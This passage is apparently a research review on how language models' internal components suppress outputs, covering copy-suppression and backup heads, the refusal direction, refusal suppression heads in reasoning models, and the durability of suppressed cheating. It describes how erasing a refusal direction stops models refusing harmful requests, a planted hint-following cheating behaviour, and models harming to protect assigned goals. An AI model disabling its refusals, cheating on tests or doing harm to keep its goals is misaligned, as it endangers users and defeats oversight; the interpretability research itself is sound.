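Lee and colleagues studied one behaviour and one training method, and other methods seem to have different effects. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning largely preserved a model's internal features, while supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, dropped many of them and added new ones. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared six preference-training methods in three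 model families. PPO and SimPO mostly kept the existing geometry of the activations. In two of the families, DPO rotated features that the original and trained models shared, and ORPO weakened features related to the preferences. All three models had already received instruction training, so the comparison provides little evidence about how these methods change a model trained only to predict text.

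A model may keep a representation but lose the tendency to act on it, so a more direct test is to train the model further and see whether the old behaviour returns. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports that aligned models drift back towards their pretrained behaviour under further training that reverses the alignment, and that more deeply aligned models do so faster. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), the theory behind this result attributes the drift to the pretraining text being vastly larger than the alignment data. This explanation is statistical and does not require a part of the model that resists. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) looked for the drift after harmless further training on multiple-choice questions and Python code, and did not find it.

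In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following hints that pointed to a wrong answer, so that they could track the behaviour. They then suppressed the cheating with several methods and trained the model again. Their own method, PEARL, uses reinforcement learning and starts some practice answers partway through a cheating response, so that the model learns to recover. The table shows how often the model switched from a correct answer to the wrong one the hint pointed to.

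| Method | After suppression | After unrelated reasoning data | After 2,000 cheating examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| Standard reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

The cheating rate was 26.1% before the researchers planted the behaviour and 70.3% afterwards. Training on unrelated data roughly doubled the remaining cheating but left it well below 26.1%, so this result gives no sign that the planted behaviour had survived suppression intact. The cheating examples in the last column could have taught the model to cheat again rather than revived the planted behaviour. The researchers had also used 2,000 examples to plant the behaviour, so if the training settings were similar, cheating was harder to teach the second time. The ranking of methods differs in the smaller Qwen3-4B, where supervised fine-tuning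 held up better than PEARL against 2,000 cheating examples.

Developers may therefore be able to influence how thoroughly post-training displaces a tendency. Lee and colleagues asked whether training could eliminate the components that produce toxic text instead of bypassing them, and *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a method that aims to do this.

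### From conflicting computations to conflicting goals

A clash between training objectives doesn't explain the best-understood suppressive components, because GPT-2 Small and the Pythia models developed suppressive heads even though they were trained only to predict text. If the smaller objectives within prediction, such as repeating names and avoiding needless repetition, counted as competing goals, then every correction would be a conflict of goals, and the view would predict nothing that the calibration view doesn't.

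It is plausible but hard to establish that each training objective gives an assistant its own separate components. The forbidden-fact study used only the chat versions of Llama-2, so it can't show whether the suppressors came from chat training. McDougall and colleagues found attention heads in Llama-2 that suppress copied words, and chat training may have adapted such heads to obey bans. Marks and colleagues cite several studies in which a model's internal features kept similar meanings through post-training. If one component serves several objectives, we can't tell which of them is responsible just from seeing the component work against an output. Repeating the forbidden-fact experiment on the base models, before chat training, would help if they follow the ban often enough to measure.

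The hardest step in the goal-conflict view is inferring conflicting goals from conflicting computations. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) studies models whose training data contained contradictory facts, and uses patching to locate and change the conflicting knowledge. Two stored facts can push a model towards different answers without either being a goal.

A more dramatic case is "answer thrashing", which Anthropic describes in a section of its system card for the model Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Answer Thrashing*, an online digest of that section, the model repeatedly wrote "81.0 mW" in one transcript although its reasoning supported 405 or 810, and added "I keep writing the wrong number!" The digest reports that answer thrashing occurs in about 0.01% of transcripts. It requires only that one computation favours the number from the reasoning and another favours a different string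 of digits, even though it looks like a struggle between two agents.

Goals can still conflict in the behaviour of a whole model. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026), for example, tests models in situations where they can keep an assigned goal only by doing harm. Finding a component that affects this choice would not show that the component has a goal of its own.

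An effect that survives when researchers block its usual route would not be enough to support the strong version either. Self-repair occurs even in models that have only learned to predict text, and in Sen Sharma and colleagues' experiment, cutting off the 122 goal heads from the task description did little harm because other heads compensated. Researchers would need to find a component whose effect on the outcome stays the same across settings that require different outputs, and that no instruction in the prompt explains. The refusal suppression heads in reasoning models are a better place to look than head 10.7, because they oppose a behaviour that developers deliberately instilled through post-training.

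## Heads and directions that suppress refusal

The suppressive heads in GPT-2 and Pythia lower the score of a particular word, but no single word defines a refusal. Researchers therefore look for heads that lower a probe's score or the model's activation along a refusal direction. Much of the uncertainty about these heads is about what the probe or direction measures.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, obtained such a direction from simple averages. They ran 13 open chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. For each layer and token position they computed

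$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H} x(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B} x(t)$$

where $H$ is the set of harmful instructions, $B$ is the set of harmless ones, and $x(t)$ is the residual stream on instruction $t$. Features that vary within each set tend to average out, which leaves the way the two sets differ on average. This gives one candidate vector per layer and position. The researchers kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions while changing other behaviour least.

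Arditi et al. (2024) claimed that a single direction mediates refusal in each of the models they studied, which ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Erasing the direction from the activations largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The claim is about what the model represents, and leaves open how many heads and neurons write along the direction and how the model recognises a harmful request.

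The direction may also carry a judgement about harm as well as a tendency to decline, because it comes from comparing harmful instructions with harmless ones. When Arditi and colleagues added it while Gemma 7B was responding to a question about the health benefits of yoga, the model declined on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) splits the refusal direction of a later Gemma model into parts that produce different kinds of refusal, one with warnings about dangerous content and another with more general deflections. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi found in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2026) that a single direction separates refusal from the model's other abilities less cleanly in reasoning models.

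### A drop just before the answer

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* follows refusal through a reasoning model's text with a linear probe. Given the residual stream $h$ at some token, the probe computes

$$P(\text{refusal} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $w$ and $b$ are learned and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The paper calls the result the *refusal score*. For each model, the researchers collected harmful prompts that it refused and harmless prompts that it answered. They trained the probe on the last layer's residual stream at the final token before the answer. It classified more than 95% of held-out examples correctly and also did well on harmful prompts from another benchmark.

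The researchers then computed the score at every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. In models with poor safety results, the score on harmful prompts rose gradually, levelled off during the reasoning, and fell abruptly at the last few tokens. The researchers called this drop the *refusal cliff*. Before the drop, the score was about as high as in better-aligned versions of the same models.

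The study tested ten models. Five learned to reason through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and five through distillation, which means training on text written by a stronger model. The drop appears in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, both distilled from DeepSeek's R1. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking show little or no drop, and in well-aligned models the score may rise at the end.

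The score falls at the tokens that mark the end of the reasoning, which are the same in every response. The drop doesn't occur on harmless prompts, which suggests that these tokens alone don't cause it, although the score starts low on those prompts and has little room to fall. The drop is larger in deeper layers. Cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer at once shrank the drop and made the model refuse more often. The reasoning therefore seems to contribute to the drop, and it can affect the closing tokens only through attention.

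The size of the drop doesn't reliably show how strongly heads oppose refusal, because $\sigma$ flattens large values. Suppose some heads subtract 4 from the raw value $w \cdot h + b$. If that value starts at 2, the score falls from 0.88 to 0.12. If it starts at 8, the score falls only from 0.9997 to 0.98. A well-aligned model could therefore contain heads that oppose refusal just as strongly but show almost no drop, because its raw value starts higher. Comparing the raw values across models would test this.

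### Scoring and removing the heads

To find the heads responsible, the researchers isolated the vector $o$ that each head adds to the residual stream at the position of the drop, and applied the probe to that vector alone, without the final $\sigma$:

$$s = w \cdot o + b$$

This is direct logit attribution with the probe's direction in place of a token's unembedding vector. Every head's score includes the constant $b$, so a head that writes nothing scores $b$ instead of zero. The paper treats scores near 1 as promoting refusal and scores near 0 as suppressing it, which would suit probabilities better than raw values. The ranking of heads is the same for both. Like standard direct logit attribution, the method leaves out a head's effects on later components.

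The refusal suppression heads, those that pushed most strongly against refusal, were few and scattered across the deeper layers. The researchers tested them by setting their outputs to zero and rescaling the result so that the model still produced coherent text. They tried cutoffs of 1%, 3% and 10%. If the percentages refer to all the heads in a model, 3% is about 31 of the 1,024 in R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

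Removing 10% of the heads more than doubled the refusal score. Removing 3% brought the share of harmful answers below 10%, as judged by a separate classifier. The unmodified 8B model gave harmful answers 32.0% of the time on a benchmark of plainly harmful requests and 19.0% of the time on a benchmark of disguised requests. The unmodified 7B model's rates were 31.2% and 38.0%.

The higher refusal score is weak evidence because the researchers chose these heads for lowering that same score. The fall in harmful answers is stronger evidence because the classifier was not used to choose the heads. But *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* reports no comparison with randomly chosen heads. Removing 3% of a model's heads could make it worse at many things, including writing a usable answer to a harmful request, and a confused answer counts as harmless. The researchers avoided removing more than 3% when generating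 text because the output might collapse. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), which concerns multiple-choice safety tests, used random heads from the same layers as a control, and removing them changed little.

The paper also doesn't test whether models without these heads refuse harmless requests more often. Heads that let a model answer ordinary questions would lower the refusal score too, and removing them would make the model safer only by making it less willing to answer anything. The paper reports general knowledge and reasoning scores for models retrained on examples chosen by the size of the drop, but not for models with heads removed. It acknowledges that removing heads may damage other abilities, and that self-repair can hide part of a head's effect.

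### Heads that support refusal

*When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) includes a random-head comparison, but for heads with the opposite role. The paper studies *reasoning-induced misalignment*, a rise in harmful answers that accompanies stronger or longer reasoning. The researchers compared Qwen3 models' answers with and without reasoning first. A judge model rated answers to harmful requests on a five-point scale, and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful.

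| Model | Harmful answers without reasoning | Harmful answers with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15.4% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.8% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.6% | 23.1% |

These figures fit the finding that shortening the distilled models' reasoning made them refuse more often. They also suggest that reasoning can make a model less safe even without a clear drop in its refusal score, since the Qwen3 reasoning model in the other study showed little or no drop.

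When a Qwen3 model answers without reasoning first, its text still contains an opening and a closing reasoning marker with nothing between them. Yan and colleagues looked for heads that attended strongly to this empty section on harmful requests. In Qwen3-4B, removing those heads lowered a probe's measure of refusal more than removing random heads did. This supports the claim that the heads help maintain refusal, though a probe score is less direct evidence than a count of refused requests.

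Yan and colleagues conclude that these heads support refusal by attending less to reasoning. Their main example shows only that one head attends to the empty section in direct mode and to a template token marking the assistant's turn in reasoning mode. They compare the two modes at the first generated token, when the model seems not to have written any reasoning yet. To show that the head attends less to reasoning, they would need to compare its attention at the start of the final answer.

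The most influential supporting heads are in the lower layers, and the suppression heads are in the deeper ones. Early heads may help build the refusal signal and late heads subtract from it, much as head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small subtracts from predictions made by earlier layers. But the two studies used different models and different ways of finding heads. Researchers could test whether the two kinds are connected by removing the early heads in a distilled model and checking whether the late heads then subtract less.

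### Familiar names and the default of declining

Users often need a model to suppress a refusal. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024, has a mechanism that does this for questions about people. Researchers traced it by training a second network to reproduce the model's computation with *features*, patterns of activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts. One group of features represents being unable to answer, and it seems to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group, while features for familiar people and known answers inhibit it.

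When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, nothing inhibited the "can't answer" features, and the model replied with an apology that it had no definite record of such a person. When they asked about Michael Jordan, the familiar-name features inhibited those features and the model answered "Basketball". Artificially activating the known-answer features on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport. Inhibiting them on the Jordan question sometimes made it express uncertainty.

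The same mechanism can produce a false answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Familiar-name features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name, even though it could not recall a suitable paper. Inhibiting those features strongly enough made the model decline. The model seems to have used familiarity with a person as evidence that it could answer a question about them, which is usually a good guess.

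The account is incomplete. The interventions had to be large compared with the features' ordinary activity, and activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. But Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in *Do I Know This Entity?*, using a different model and method. They found directions that indicate whether a model recognises a person or thing, and found that adjusting these directions can make a model refuse questions about things it knows, or invent facts about things it doesn't.

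Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found that the processes behind declining for lack of knowledge and declining for safety overlap. They wrote 213 sets of four matched questions, each with an unanswerable question, a harmful one, and an acceptable version of both. They computed a direction for each kind of refusal by subtracting the activations on the acceptable version from those on the unanswerable or harmful one.

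In six models, the cosine similarity between the two directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, whereas unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would usually have a similarity close to 0. The shared part raised the logits of words like "sorry" and lowered those of words like "sure". The two kinds of refusal differed mainly in the last layers, which led Son and colleagues to propose that models first commit to refusing and then specify why.

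Safety refusals and knowledge refusals overlap unevenly. A probe trained to detect safety refusals also classified between 80% and 86% of the knowledge questions correctly, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58% to 63% of the safety questions correctly, where chance is 50%. A head that weakens the shared part could therefore affect both kinds of refusal, while one that acts only on a knowledge-specific part might not affect safety refusals. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) also found that heads tied to hallucination overlap with heads tied to refusal. Neither result shows that the familiar-name mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku weakens safety refusals.

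### Whether a probe score is an intention

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* interprets the probe's high score during reasoning as an intention to refuse, which the model then abandons. A more cautious interpretation is that the model recognises a harmful request during its reasoning and then answers it anyway. The probe's training examples can't distinguish between these interpretations, because the refused prompts were harmful and the answered ones were harmless. A probe could classify them accurately just by detecting harm.

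The drop shows that the probe doesn't simply detect a harmful prompt, since the prompt is still harmful when the score falls. But the probe was trained only on the final token, and the researchers applied it to thousands of earlier ones. The same direction could carry information about harm during the reasoning and about the coming answer at the end. The drop could then reflect a change in what the direction represents rather than a change in whether the model is going to refuse.

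Yan and colleagues used separate probes for harm and refusal. One distinguished harmful from harmless requests. The other used only harmful requests and distinguished those the model refused from those it answered. In Qwen3-4B, harmful and harmless requests remained separable throughout the text, with or without reasoning. Refusal and compliance separated clearly when the model answered without reasoning, especially around the empty reasoning section, but overlapped when the researchers averaged over the reasoning tokens.

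This shows that a score from a probe trained on both differences at once is ambiguous. It doesn't refute the other study, because Qwen3-4B isn't one of the models in which that study found a drop, and averaging over a long text can hide a signal that appears in only part of it. Other evidence also separates harmfulness from refusal. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for particular dangers feed into features for harmful requests, which then promote refusal. Yamaguchi and colleagues also cite work by Jiachen Zhao and colleagues (2025) showing that models can represent the two separately.

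In their own experiments, they generated five separate reasoning texts for each of 1,946 prompts, then five answers from each text. Answers that followed the same reasoning text agreed much more than answers to the same prompt in general, so the reasoning affects whether a model refuses. On prompts where the reasoning text made the difference, the first few sentences often settled whether R1-Distill-Llama-8B refused, whereas the outcome settled more gradually in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

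R1-Distill-Llama-8B is also one of the models whose refusal score drops sharply. If its opening sentences have already made compliance likely on some prompts, a high refusal score in the middle of the reasoning can't mean that the model is still likely to refuse them. The late drop may instead be when the probe can first detect an outcome that was likely from the start. Yamaguchi and colleagues selected these prompts because their outcomes depended on the reasoning, so the same may not be true of most harmful prompts. Measuring the refusal score on the same texts, separately for those that end in refusal and those that end in compliance, would settle whether the score reflects an intention, since an intention should predict the outcome before the drop.

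An intention should also help cause the outcome. The high refusal score lasts, as Sen Sharma and colleagues require of a goal, but *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* does not test whether it influences what the model does. Researchers could test this by raising the score only during the reasoning, leaving the closing tokens untouched, and seeing whether the model refuses more often. Until they do, "refusal-related signal" is a better name than "intention" for what the score measures.

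### A suppressed refusal, a switch or eroded training

The goal-conflict view fits the sequence in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* most naturally. The model detects a problem, some heads suppress refusal, and the model answers. Removing those heads makes harmful answers rarer. These results would support the weak version of the view if the heads came from training for helpfulness or reasoning and the refusal signal came from safety training, but the study doesn't trace the origin of either. It also gives no reason to think that the heads pursue compliance as a goal, since a fixed operation that lowers the refusal signal would produce the same results.

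A second interpretation is that the heads are part of the normal mechanism for switching between answering and declining. An assistant that tends to decline by default needs something to lower that tendency when it has an answer. The familiar-name features in Claude 3.5 Haiku do this for factual questions, and refusal suppression heads could do it more generally, perhaps by responding to a long and detailed attempt at the task. This resembles the calibration view, because the heads would correct a refusal signal that is too strong on most requests, but would occasionally suppress it wrongly on a harmful one.

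The missing test on harmless requests would help distinguish these readings. Researchers could remove the heads and give the model ordinary questions along with harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. If the model refused these much more often, the heads would normally be doing something useful. The switching explanation would be much less plausible if refusals rose only on harmful requests. Researchers would again need to remove random heads from the same layers for comparison.

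The third reading is a form of the training-artifact view, in which later reasoning training erodes earlier safety training. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on grade-school mathematics problems with worked solutions, and the rate of harmful answers rose by about 5 percentage points on average. Training on the same problems with the reasoning removed, so that the models only had to copy information from the text, lowered the rate by only 0.05 points. But in five of the eight models, harmful answers became less common after training on solutions edited to remove shortcuts such as seeking easy confirmation.

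Some neurons were especially active when models refused. Switching them off raised the rate of harmful answers by 13.3 points on average and lowered accuracy in mathematics by 18.2 points. Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered the two figures by 2.2 and 7.3 points. Refusal and mathematics therefore seem to share some neurons, and training for one may disturb the other. Across eight checkpoints of Qwen3-4B, the rise in harmful answers correlated strongly (0.89) with a measure of how far the activity of these neurons shifted from safety to mathematics. The correlation averaged 0.65 across four models and was only 0.30 in one model.

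This kind of erosion doesn't require suppression heads, because a weaker refusal signal can fail even if nothing opposes it more strongly. In the earlier example, a head that always subtracts 4 has little effect when the model's raw value is 8 but reverses the outcome when it is 2. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* similarly reports that a different kind of fine-tuning reduced the activity of heads that support refusal and left other heads largely unchanged. The suppression heads in a reasoning model might therefore predate its reasoning training and matter only because the signal they oppose has weakened.

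*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares models after plain supervised fine-tuning (SFT), SFT with reasoning added to the examples, and the preference-training method ORPO. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same attention head opposed refusal after all three, with an effect of −0.33 after plain SFT, −0.20 after SFT with reasoning and −0.15 after ORPO. In Qwen3-8B, a late MLP block strongly opposed refusal (−0.36) only after training with reasoning. So reasoning training may create a suppressor in one model and weaken an existing one in another.

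The same study found that attacks succeeded less often when the training included reasoning or preferences, which suggests that reasoning training does not always erode safety. Its training data included safety examples, unlike the mathematics problems that Yan and colleagues used. The effect on safety may depend more on what the reasoning is about than on whether a model learns to reason.

Erosion is also a poor description of the two distilled models with the clearest drop, because they had little safety training to erode. DeepSeek made them by training Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had not been through a chat assistant's safety training, on about 800,000 samples of R1's output. Their tendency to refuse therefore probably came mostly from those samples. They may have learned to imitate R1's remarks about harmful requests more reliably than its refusals, which would leave them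 with a strong signal of harm that only weakly affects the answer.

Checkpoints from such a distillation run would help, as they did for Pythia. If heads suppress refusal from the first checkpoint, before the model refuses anything reliably, they probably come from pretraining. If they start only once refusals become common, they look more like a correction of excessive refusal, and removing them should make the model decline harmless requests.

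## Whether opposition is a reaction to damage or was there all along

Self-repair, in which other components make up for a missing one, can look like a response that protects the model's behaviour from damage. The strong version of the goal-conflict view predicts such a response, because a part of the model that works towards an outcome should work through another route when researchers block the usual one. On the calibration and training-artifact views, no component has to detect the damage. A component that was already subtracting from a signal before researchers intervened will subtract less when the signal is weaker.

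### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

When Wang and colleagues removed the three name mover heads on the Mary-and-John task, other heads that had contributed little began to write the correct name. They called these backup name mover heads. The negative heads also suppressed the correct name less. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much the backup heads compensate. Setting the three name movers to zero changed GPT-2 Small's preference for the correct name by only 0.28 logits, from a starting value of 2.57. Removing eight backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of all these heads' separate effects.

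McGrath and colleagues found a similar pattern when they removed whole layers from a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and tested it on factual prompts. They named it the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that regrew its severed heads.

McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the self-repair on the Mary-and-John task to copy suppression. Without the name movers, head 10.7 has less to suppress, so this part of the repair requires no reaction to damage. The other 61% could have come from heads that were inactive until the name movers failed.

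### Partial and noisy repair

Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair on ordinary text instead of a single task. They replaced one attention head's output at a time with its output on unrelated text, and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the contribution the head had lost:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models showed some self-repair, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the other components overcorrected, so the model did better without the head. For some heads in Pythia 410M, the size of the head's contribution was hardly related to the effect of removing it. If self-repair is a mechanism for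 defending the model's predictions, it would have to be a very unreliable one.

Some of the repair comes from the final layer normalization and not from other components. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the residual stream shortens the stream, so the normalization shrinks everything else less. If $S$ is the divisor before the removal and $S'$ the divisor afterwards, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

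Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the lost head had contributed 0.5, and the divisor falls by about 2%, so that $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other head or neuron has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization accounts for perhaps 30% of the self-repair of direct effects. Normalization is also why there was some repair even for heads in the last layer, which have nothing after them to compensate.

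Rushing and Nanda traced another part of self-repair to a small set of neurons in late MLP layers, and the set differed between prompts. These neurons normally erase some of what earlier components write, but they erase less when that earlier output is missing. Rushing and Nanda called this anti-erasure and concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

Copy suppression and anti-erasure both look like opposition that weakens when its target disappears. But an ordinary ablation gives only two measurements, one with the component and one without it. A neuron whose opposition shrinks in proportion to the missing signal can produce the same two numbers as one that switches from opposition to support when the signal falls below some level. To tell them apart, researchers need to weaken the signal in steps.

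### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues did this on a task where models judged whether a factual statement was true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed in only one detail, such as a building's city. In each model they identified a *core* of one or two neurons that strongly supported the correct answer. Replacing these neurons' values with the ones they take on the partner statement removed between 52.7% and 56.6% of the model's preference for the correct answer.

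The researchers then varied how much of the true-or-false signal the core carried. If $a$ is a core neuron's ordinary activation on a statement, and $m$ is the midpoint between that value and its activation on the partner, they set the neuron to

$$a(\lambda) = m + \lambda\,(a - m)$$

The dose, $\lambda$, sets the neuron's value. At +1 the neuron has its ordinary value. At −1 it has its value from the partner statement, which inverts the signal. At 0 it has the midpoint of these two values, which carries no information about which statement is true.

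To measure what a later component contributed at each dose, they replaced its activation with the one it would have on the partner statement, with the core set to the same dose there. The contribution $E$ is the resulting fall in the model's preference for the correct verdict. It is positive for a component that supports the verdict and negative for one that opposes it. Ahmad and colleagues propose that $E$ follows a straight line:

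$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The slope $\gamma$ is the component's coupling to the core, and "own" is what it contributes when the core carries no signal. A component with a negative slope is a counterweight. One with a positive slope is a *relay*, which passes the core's signal on. Take a counterweight with own = 0.5 and $\gamma$ = −1.5:

| State of the core's signal | Dose | Contribution to the correct verdict |
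|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +1 | −1.0 |
| Half strength | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| Removed | 0 | +0.5 |
| Inverted | −1 | +2.0 |

The component follows the same rule, with the same two constants, in every row, although an experimenter who compared only the first and third rows would see it switch from opposing the correct verdict to supporting it as soon as the core failed. If the component responded only to a failure, its contribution would have stayed near −1.0 until the signal fell below some threshold and then risen.

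The dose also shows why ordinary ablations are hard to compare. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, with a midpoint of 4. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which is beyond full inversion. On the false statement it gives a dose of +2, which exaggerates the signal instead of removing it. Replacing the activation with an average gives a dose near 0 for a typical pair, but the dose can be far from 0 when the two activations are close together. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in magnitude. Using the output from a random statement in a balanced set has roughly equal chances of causing almost no change or nearly full inversion. This could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw, though their experiments used ordinary web text, which has no paired statements for calculating a dose.

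### Counterweights in four models

Ahmad and colleagues used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They picked candidate components from the weights alone, looking for neurons and other directions whose output makes words such as "true", "wrong" or "fake" more or less likely. The core could affect 81 of these, and 68 had a slope reliably different from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays). Of the other 13, seven had slopes that could easily have been zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cutoff. The ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold for components in general, because the researchers chose ones connected to words about truth.

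One counterweight in Gemma is a neuron that raises the scores of words like "wrong". Its contribution, summed over true and false statements, went from −2.1 in the ordinary run to +1.1 when the researchers fully inverted the core's signal. The strongest counterweight in Qwen went from −5.7 to −1.0 over the same range, so it still made the answer worse. This neuron began to support the verdict only when the researchers pushed the core beyond the values it normally takes.

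A counterweight can still support the correct verdict in ordinary use, because it is defined by its slope, and a large positive "own" can outweigh the slope. One direction in Mistral had an "own" of 0.302 and a slope of −0.083, so it supported the verdict by about 0.22 in the ordinary run. Its support increased slightly as the core weakened, so it looks more like a graded backup than an opponent.

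The researchers fitted the straight line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested it against measurements of the components at +0.5 and −0.5. The predictions missed by a median of 9% of each component's range and explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model. These results show that the response changes smoothly, but not that it is exactly linear, because a curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the error on the new measurements. Beyond full inversion, the responses levelled off and the line no longer applied.

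A smooth average is also weaker evidence than a smooth response on every prompt. The held-out measurements are averages over several hundred pairs of statements, so they could rise gradually even if a neuron switched on abruptly at a different dose for each statement. Plotting the response for each statement would show whether this happens. Neither result would change the finding that many of these components already opposed the verdict before anyone intervened on the core.

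Three further results suggest that the coupling is a property of the trained network rather than a product of the experiment. The first comes from the weights. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the directions each component reads match the direction in which the core writes, relative to 2,000 random readers in the same layer. Components with a closer match tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The score does not indicate whether the slope is positive or negative, so it can't be used to distinguish a counterweight from a relay. It also correlates with a component's ordinary contribution about as strongly as with its slope.

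The same counterweights responded in the same way in the base models, which had no instruction tuning. Gemma's "wrong" neuron opposed the verdict in both versions, at −1.0 in the base version and −2.2 in the instruction-tuned one, and supported it in both once the researchers had pushed the core far enough. In Llama, two of the four components compared clearly opposed the verdict only in the instruction-tuned version, although they responded to the dose in both. Post-training therefore seems to have strengthened some of this opposition without creating the coupling.

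The third result rules out normalization as the main cause. A change in the final divisor multiplies every contribution by the same positive number, so it can't turn a negative contribution into a positive one. Normalization accounted for at most 4.5% of the response in the strongest counterweights of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The earlier estimate of 30% is consistent with this because it came from experiments that removed a head's output. Removing the output shortens the residual stream in a way that swapping in a value from another statement does not.

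### The Mary-and-John heads again

The original case of self-repair is a fairer test because other researchers had chosen the model, the task and the heads. In GPT-2 Small, Ahmad and colleagues used two of the name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, as the core and varied their signal on 300 pairs of sentences with the names swapped. Ten of the previously identified heads are in later layers, where the change can reach them. Seven of these followed the line, and all seven were counterweights, including five of the seven backup heads in those layers.

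The copy-suppressing head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.886, seven times that of the next head. The slopes of the five backup heads ranged from −0.018 to −0.127. So these heads respond in proportion to the missing signal, but the largest response comes from a head that was already suppressing the correct name.

The other negative head, 11.10, did not fit the line at first. Its response fell and then rose as the dose changed. The researchers suspected that it received much of the core's signal through head 10.7, which was also changing. When they controlled 10.7 along with the two name movers, 11.10's response became nearly straight and almost four times as steep. An irregular response to ablation can therefore come from a chain of regular couplings.

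These results support a standing coupling, one already present in the ordinary run, for most of the components that Ahmad and colleagues tested. The tests covered one true-or-false question, read at one token, and one task with two names. They do not show that all self-repair works this way. The researchers acknowledge that their results do not rule out a component that has almost no coupling in the ordinary run and switches on only after an ablation.

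### Looking for idle backups

Gong and colleagues went looking for components of that kind. Their method, *conditional co-ablation*, removes each candidate head twice, once from the intact model and once from a model that has already lost a chosen primary set of heads. The score is the growth in the candidate's effect:

$$\text{score}_u = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed after the primary set}) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed from the intact model})$$

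Here $\mathcal{E}$ measures how much the removal changes the model's output probabilities. The score is high for a head whose removal does almost nothing at first but a lot of damage later, and zero for a head whose removal has the same effect in both cases, however large.

With the three name movers as the primary set, the method ranked the eight known backup heads near the top of 141 candidates. A known backup head scored higher than a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model and 50% for chance. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the selected heads at their ordinary outputs, the model's preference for the correct name fell sharply, so these heads do much of the repair.

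This can be consistent with the dose results, even though measurements on the intact model seem to miss the backups, because a single ablation can miss a fixed coupling. Suppose a head has an "own" of 1 and a slope of −1. In the ordinary run the two cancel, so the head contributes nothing and removing it has no effect. Once the core's signal is gone, the head contributes 1. Gong and colleagues would call this head dormant, while Ahmad and colleagues would call it a counterweight. Co-ablation compares only two states, so it can't distinguish high-scoring heads that respond linearly from those with a real threshold. Running the dose experiment on the heads it finds would separate the two, especially in the eight models other than GPT-2 Small in which Gong and colleagues applied their method.

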